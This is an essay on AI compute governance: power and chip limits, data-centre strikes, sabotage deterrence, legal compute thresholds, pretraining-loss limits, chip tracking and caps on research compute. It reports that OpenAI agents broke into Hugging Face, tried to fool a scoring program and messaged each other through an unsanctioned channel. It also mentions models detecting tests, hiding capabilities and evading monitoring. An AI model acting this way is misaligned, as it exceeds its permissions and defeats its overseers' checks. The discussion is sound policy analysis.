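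Electricity might be a tighter constraint than chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100 equivalents need just over 10 gigawatts of power. At the same efficiency, 103 million H100 equivalents would use about 600 terawatt-hours a year. The 140 million Blackwell chips, at two kilowatts each including the rest of the data centre, would use about 2,500 terawatt-hours. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That projected growth of about 465 terawatt-hours would not cover even the lower estimate.

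Grid connections are already slow. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) projects that 10 to 15 per cent of data centres will still be waiting to be connected in 2030, although building in better-supplied regions could allow nearly all of that capacity to be used. Money could also run short. Five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts a 75 per cent increase in 2026. At that growth rate, they would spend more than $2 trillion a year by 2028. Investors would presumably support this only if AI revenue already equalled a large share of what firms now pay in wages.

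More efficient models and chips would loosen all these limits. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that one leading company would run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human speed by late 2027, using 6 per cent of its compute. A shortage of compute could plausibly delay the replacement of most knowledge workers by several years, but probably not by decades. While chips remain scarce, firms will tend to use them where labour costs most, so they may automate highly paid office work before low-paid work.

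Culture could change with much less hardware. If a billion people each received 10,000 tokens a day from an AI companion, adviser or entertainer, running the example model from earlier would take about 58,000 H100s at their theoretical maximum speed. Even ten times as many chips would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock. People might therefore hand over much of their conversation and entertainment to AI while most of them still had jobs.

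### Objections to the scenario

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose their place in society. Data centres need investors, power lines and planning permission, and a country with mass unemployment might withdraw all of these. Firms also lose customers when workers lose their wages. Kulveit and colleagues think that spending by AI-run businesses could replace much of that demand, and that governments under competitive pressure would find it hard to stop.

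People could also live on shares, pensions or a state income after AI had taken their jobs. Retired people in rich democracies have a good deal of political influence without doing paid work, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments still depend on those workers. No state has ever run without human labour, so it is hard to know whether property and voting rights would survive in one that did. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution might keep people prosperous, but doubt that it would keep them in control.

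Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owner may be a firm or ministry whose incentives have drifted away from what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that managing this risk would depend in large part on how society adopts AI after developers have built the models, and on whether AI meets people's needs.

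### Weapons and military planning

Competition over AI could also lead to a war between states or make one worse. Many AI weapons need very little compute. Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving takes up to 10^17 FLOP by the estimate given earlier, or about 7×10^12 FLOP/s, which is roughly a sixtieth of what an H100 delivers. A drone that picks out a vehicle and steers towards it does similar work. A small onboard chip can manage this, even when the enemy jams the drone's radio. An army could therefore fly a million such drones without a data centre, using a cheap chip in each one.

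Data centres matter more for planning, intelligence and weapons research, where larger models and more copies of them can help. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI might take hardly any compute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that faster warfare leaves leaders less time to decide, and that weaker states losing ground may be most tempted to automate launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation.

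### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. In October, after Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. People across Russia had trouble sending emails and making payments.

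The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that data centres are hard to defend because they are large, fixed and usually above ground. They are also slow to replace. In September, AWS gave up on restoring data stored only at two of the damaged sites. Yandex's supercomputers use American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to buy again. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) expects attacks on data centres even in conflicts short of war.

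These attacks show that drones can put a data centre out of action. They are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme, because Iran and Ukraine were each already at war, and Russia is far behind the leaders in AI.

### A rival's lead as a reason to attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the fear of falling behind could be reason enough for a state to attack a rival's AI project. They think no great power would let a rival build AI far better than its own, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, beginning with covert interference in training runs and moving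 on to cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Compute makes this fear stronger. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the gap is growing. A lead of a few months would also matter far more if AI research began to speed itself up. A defender of MAIM, replying to critics in the discussion of Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggests that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a clear enough danger to justify sabotage.

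*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains with a formal model why restraint may be harder here than with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if victory is worth at least:

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, victory must be worth at least 1,020 if the strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, and at least 100,000 if the chance is 1 per cent. Submarines and hidden missiles keep that chance low, so each side can safely wait. In the model of the AI race, a state that waits loses everything if its rival succeeds and also suffers the disaster if the rival loses control, so both states have a reason to rush.

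The model assumes that the first state to succeed wins total dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, the state that came second could still retaliate, so it would have much less to fear from waiting.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would know when to act, because AI improves in small steps, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. The attack might also fail, because the rival could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. And the threat may not be believable. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

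Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He fears that both sides would watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM is based entirely on striking first.

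AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies in defense of deterrence that powerful states would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their existence, whatever the rival promised. This is a good reason to expect states to have this fear, but they would still find it hard to know when to act. Another AI Frontiers essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, treats that difficulty as more serious than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

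MAIM also works only while advanced AI needs large data centres that rivals can find and damage. Developers who trained models across many hidden sites would escape the threat. States might protect their projects so well that cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that rivals would then have only missiles left, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

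Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want an AI industry that can survive an attack. Such protection would make a first strike less attractive, but scattered and hidden data centres would be much harder to inspect, including under a treaty to limit AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could instead reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead against them.

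Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would attack over AI alone. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

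### Could AI systems themselves be the victims?

Some people worry about harm to AI systems as well as harm from them. If AI systems can suffer, developers and users might mistreat enormous numbers of them, perhaps without realising it. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, because that depends on unresolved questions about consciousness, such as whether the right computation is enough to produce experience or whether experience requires a living body.

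If they can, the possible harm grows with inference compute. At the earlier ceiling of 20 copies per H100, the world's stock at the end of 2025 could run 400 million copies of the example model, though the real number would be far lower. It is also unclear what to count as a mind, since one set of parameters can serve hundreds of conversations at once, which might amount to one mind, hundreds or none. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the number of minds may be a poor guide to how much welfare is at stake, since some minds might be capable of far more welfare than others.

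In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to suppose that someone creates a digital mind by 2040 and to rate the overall welfare of all such minds ten years later. The median answer was 5 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strongly positive, but 20 per cent expected more suffering than wellbeing.

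## Do compute thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

The scenarios described so far need very different amounts of computing power, but most laws on advanced AI start from a single compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law imposes duties on the developer. Legislators mostly use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, so it is useful only if the models above it are more worth examining than the ones below.

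### Where the lines are

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The act's preamble counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data towards this total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

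The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model is dangerous. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it that has equivalent capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

California's threshold is ten times higher. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds to an earlier model, and the definition covers unreleased models. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer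 must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. A company with no model above 10^26 operations has none of these duties, whatever its size. The legislators acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

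New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same two numbers but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has followed with its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European, Californian and New York thresholds all count the operations used to build a model. None of them imposes duties on someone for running a very large number of copies of it.

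### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can measure it, and outsiders can check it against chips and cloud bills. They don't claim compute measures danger. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which precautions the developer must take.

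Developers can also calculate training compute before they start. By the earlier rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training the example model on 17 trillion tokens would take:

6 × (10^11 parameters) × (1.7×10^13 tokens) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million to $42 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much. A university or small start-up is therefore unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. The exact amount of compute that reinforcement learning will use is harder to predict, but a developer still knows roughly how many chips it has set aside and for how long.

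Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, is much less favourable in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker gives the example of Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7×10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker also points out that a developer can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, and a count of training operations misses much of this gain. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

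Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to revise the thresholds and add other measures. The disagreement is about whether compute is a good enough guide to which models regulators should examine first.

### How the lines have held up

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, and Anthropic said that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replied there that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more.

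If Nesov is right, California's threshold covers Anthropic's strongest models but excludes many of its others. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report on a Claude model below the threshold or to tell the state if that model caused an incident. The European threshold probably covers most of these other models, though "considerably less" allows for exceptions.

Meta reported using 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, which is well above the European threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that almost matched GPT-5 in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which is below it. The European presumption therefore applies to Llama 3.1-405B but not to Kimi K2.5, the stronger model, unless the Commission designates Kimi K2.5 separately.

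Algorithmic progress makes such cases more common each year. Suppose a developer trained a model with compute exactly at California's threshold in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed to match that model's ability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match it 14 months later with about 7×10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer would need about 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

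Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. A threshold of 5×10^24 would cover Kimi K2.5, but a year later it would have to drop to 5×10^23 to cover an equally capable model. Renting the compute for a run of that size costs roughly $700,000 to $2 million, which many universities and small companies could afford, so the threshold would lose one of its main advantages.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If models above a certain ability are dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold has to fall as better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute. If the aim is to watch whoever reaches new capabilities first, it should rise with the largest training runs, which have been growing about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold gradually gets worse at both. The recent evidence mostly supports Hooker's doubts about using a threshold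 to separate dangerous models from safe ones. It is less of a problem for Heim and Koessler's narrower proposal to use a threshold as an initial filter, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still identifies the leading developers, and the Commission can add the models it misses.

### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

A law can cover the right models and still miss what they do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California found that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, reports Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This almost certainly refers to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and not to its compute line. The definition covers four kinds of event:

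- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

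The break-in injured nobody, which rules out the first and third. The second depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The agents' conduct matches two kinds that the law lists under catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the agents obtained only a limited amount of private data, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

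The fourth clause is harder to judge. The agents tried to fool a scoring program and exchanged messages through an internal system, which OpenAI had not intended to allow. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply. The state could have decided that agents able to take over a research cluster had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but its finding implies that it read the clause more narrowly.

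The incident therefore exposed a weakness in the reporting rule that moving the compute threshold would not have fixed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California the following month to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

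Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way of collecting evidence for future policy. Companies design their own precautions, and the state checks what they report. If companies only have to report incidents that cause injuries or enormous damage, the state will not hear about many of the near misses that could supply this evidence. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations to widen incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage of development and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That power would depend on what a developer uses its AI to do, so keeping each training run small would not avoid it.

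### Tests of capability and size

A law could also base its requirements on what a model can do. Companies already use capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, and SB 53 requires large developers to define their own. A capability test could catch Kimi K2.5 or a dangerous biology model even if it took little compute to train.

Such tests come late, because developers have to build the model first, and their staff may already be using it. The result also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. A legal test would have to set a token limit, which an attacker could exceed. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A regulator with a few hundred staff still needs a way to choose which of the thousands of new models to examine, and Heim and Koessler propose using training compute for this.

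A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would apply size tests to AI developers. These include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10^26 FLOP, a number that a commission could adjust. The measure combines these tests with a separate requirement about the capability of the systems the company develops or controls.

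Spending is a better guide than a single training run to how much a developer can do with its models, since it also covers experiments and inference. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 5 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and the facilities around it in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is less reliable than spending, because a start-up may raise billions before it sells anything and a secret government project may have no revenue. A test based on developer size would also miss anyone who downloads a model and misuses it, and might cover a large company whose models are harmless. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models.

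### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss. For each token in a text it has not seen, a model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm:

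loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50 per cent. (The typical value here is a geometric mean.)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until developers can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to the programs that now check models' written reasoning. The agreement would have to come quickly, because at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models since February, a developer would go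 from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

Better methods and data lower a model's loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so a limit on loss, unlike one on compute, would not need to be tightened each year to keep up with more efficient pre-training.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but a poor basis for a limit unless other measures accompany it. One reason is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists his examples, with scores from a general capability index that Anthropic uses:

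| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

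A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica adds that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the time before the limit was lifted to find better ways to train models.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If one model divides a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another divides it into 1,800 with an average loss of 0.65, the second seems far ahead. But both have a total loss of 1,170, so they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this. The companies also measure loss on their own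 private code, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Even a single company's curve may be misleading. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its method of dividing text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Loss is calculated from the negative logarithm of these probabilities, so one such token in the test text would make the loss infinite and put the model on the permitted side of any limit. Auditors would spot this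 trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what developers could do within the limit. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still better systems. Unused pre-training improvements would also accumulate, and a thief or a company that abandoned the agreement could exploit them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, and developers could add further limits later. Anthropic proposes to track measures including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share the data with OpenAI and others. Evasion and research speed-up relate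 much more directly to the dangers of takeover and runaway research than loss does, but METR's work on Anthropic shows how hard the speed-up is to measure.

### Which dangers each trigger would catch

For each scenario described earlier, the table shows whether each trigger would bring the relevant developer or user to a regulator's attention before the harm, assuming that companies measure honestly.

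| Scenario | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Capability test | Spending or revenue | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model that helps make biological weapons | The first such models, but not cheaper successors | Yes | The first developers only | Often, but misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Biological design model | No, since the largest runs are around 10^24 | Yes, if anyone tests it | Rarely, since universities build most of them | No, since limits for language models do not apply |
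| Fraud and propaganda | No | Hardly, since very ordinary models are enough | No | No |
| Attacks on computer networks | Some of the strongest models | Yes, with a large enough token budget | Leading developers, but not attackers | Some of the strongest models |
| Takeover from inside a developer | Probably | Partly, since a model may hide what it can do | Yes | Partly |
| AI research that speeds itself up | Partly, since experiments can be small | Yes, if the test covers research | Yes | Partly |
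| Coup or mass surveillance by a government | Only the developer of the model | Only the developer of the model | Only the supplier | Only the developer of the model |

Capability tests do best in the table, but they work only if a regulator already knows the model exists and has time to test it. A training compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is most useful against takeover and runaway AI research, which are most likely to begin inside a company with a frontier model and a very large stock of chips.

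Coups and surveillance depend on what someone does with a finished model, so a regulator might set a threshold for inference compute instead of training compute. A threshold low enough to catch a system that reads everything Americans say and write would also cover a great many ordinary businesses, because the system would need only about 4,000 H100s. The world had enough chips at the end of 2025 for 5,000 clusters of that size. An inference threshold would work better against someone trying to staff a large civil service with AI, which could take about 280,000 Blackwell chips. Very few organisations could run that many, and a regulator could reasonably ask each of them how it was using the chips.

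## Does the concentration of computing power justify limits on AI development?

The compute thresholds in current law mostly determine which developers have to test their models and report on them. A government could go much further and limit how many chips anyone has, or what they do with them. The argument for such limits is that the worst scenarios, such as an AI takeover from inside a leading developer or AI research that speeds itself up, probably need very large clusters, so limiting the clusters would make those scenarios less likely. Governments may be able to enforce such limits because large clusters are hard to hide and their chips come from a handful of companies.

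The best-known version of this argument is a 2024 report by Girish Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, summarise the four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- **Detectable:** training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
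- **Excludable:** a government can keep a physical chip away from someone, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or finished models.
- **Quantifiable:** officials can count chips and measure how fast they run.
- **Made by few firms:** one company, or a very small number, dominates each of several steps in production.

These properties make limits feasible, but not necessarily a good idea. Heim and colleagues themselves say that some things are better left ungoverned, and that control over compute could entrench the powerful or infringe on liberty.

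### Which scenarios the argument covers

The first premise is true of only some scenarios. Fraud, propaganda, mass surveillance and the misuse of published models all need far less compute than a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues add small specialised models to this list, pointing out that AlphaFold 2 surpassed people at predicting protein structures and was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations.

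They also accept that better algorithms and chips will weaken compute limits. But as long as extra compute keeps producing better models, they expect the best ones to keep coming from a few developers that a government can watch. Watching those developers helps somewhat against takeover, runaway research and a coup by people with exclusive access to the strongest AI, but very little once an older model is already dangerous.

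Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that the case for limits would be much weaker if compute stopped driving progress, if algorithms improved significantly, or if distributed training advanced. Algorithms have arguably improved that much already, since the compute needed for a given capability may be falling tenfold a year.

### Could governments find the chips?

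New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. Belfield compares AI chips with the equipment that governments put under export controls to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Chips already sold are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located buildings holding only 15 per cent of the total. It was looking only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

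A data centre's visibility depends largely on its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

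The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites. But it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

A site that satellites miss could still do a lot of training. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and 1,000 could complete one of 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Detecting chips can therefore stop a secret project from matching the largest companies, but perhaps not from training a model that would recently have been at the frontier.

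### Export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. The rules cover chips above certain performance levels and the machines that make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the rules assume officials can do several things that the rules themselves give them no way to do: know who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer in a third country passes it on, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

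Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would fill six or seven clusters, each able to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Export controls still seem to have held down China's total computing power, partly by restricting Huawei's access to the best factories.

Export controls limit one country's compute relative to another's, but they don't cap the compute of the country that has the most. They would do nothing to prevent a takeover that began inside an American company. They might make war more likely if China came to fear an American lead it could not close.

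Belfield proposes using the controls as an incentive for countries to regulate frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The parties would first register each chip under a unique number, then add random audits and eventually security features on the chips. The incentive would be strong for most countries, because they cannot make advanced chips, but weaker for China, which is building its own chip industry. The agreement would give the United States no new reason to restrain its own developers.

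A narrower export control would let countries buy chips that can connect at high speed to only a few other chips. These would be adequate for running models but poor for training large ones. Heim and colleagues say that no such chips exist yet.

### Caps on research compute

A second kind of limit lets companies keep their chips but restricts how many they can use to improve AI. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then described several options for slowing it within the United States. The paper came from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

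The simplest proposed option is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A milder version would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, which would discourage them from hiding work on more capable models in it.

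Another option is a deployment lag, which would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after they finish training a model before using it for AI research. This would slow the feedback in which each model helps build the next. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, but they recognise that these judgements are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

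Auditors would need to know what each chip was doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, owner and details of the model or data involved. Software and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could cheat the basic system, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

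In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent. This leaves 3.3 times less for research, but the company's total keeps growing. If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, research compute falls behind its old path by:

ln(3.3) ÷ ln(g) years

Capping research at a fixed percentage of compute would delay research compute once and then let it grow as fast as before. The delay would be about ten months if compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025, and about 16 months if it grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate for the world as a whole. The delay in capabilities could be shorter, because a company would drop its least useful experiments first, or longer, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. To keep lengthening the delay, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage.

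### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a research cap with a deployment lag. It would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill leaves the percentage for the cap and the length of the lag blank.

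During the lag, a developer could train, test and sell a new model and use it for safety or security work, but not to automate frontier research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. From July, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would have to report monthly on their models and how they divide their compute, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

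Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, hope the bill could gain a year or so, though they call that quite optimistic. A year would give people time to negotiate federal and international rules and do more safety research. Their main objection is that the limits don't cover models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls 5.6-fold in nine months. A company subject to a nine-month lag could then use just under 10^25 FLOP to train a new model as good as a nine-month-old model trained with 5.6×10^25 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, so the exemption could soon let companies use models close to the frontier for research.

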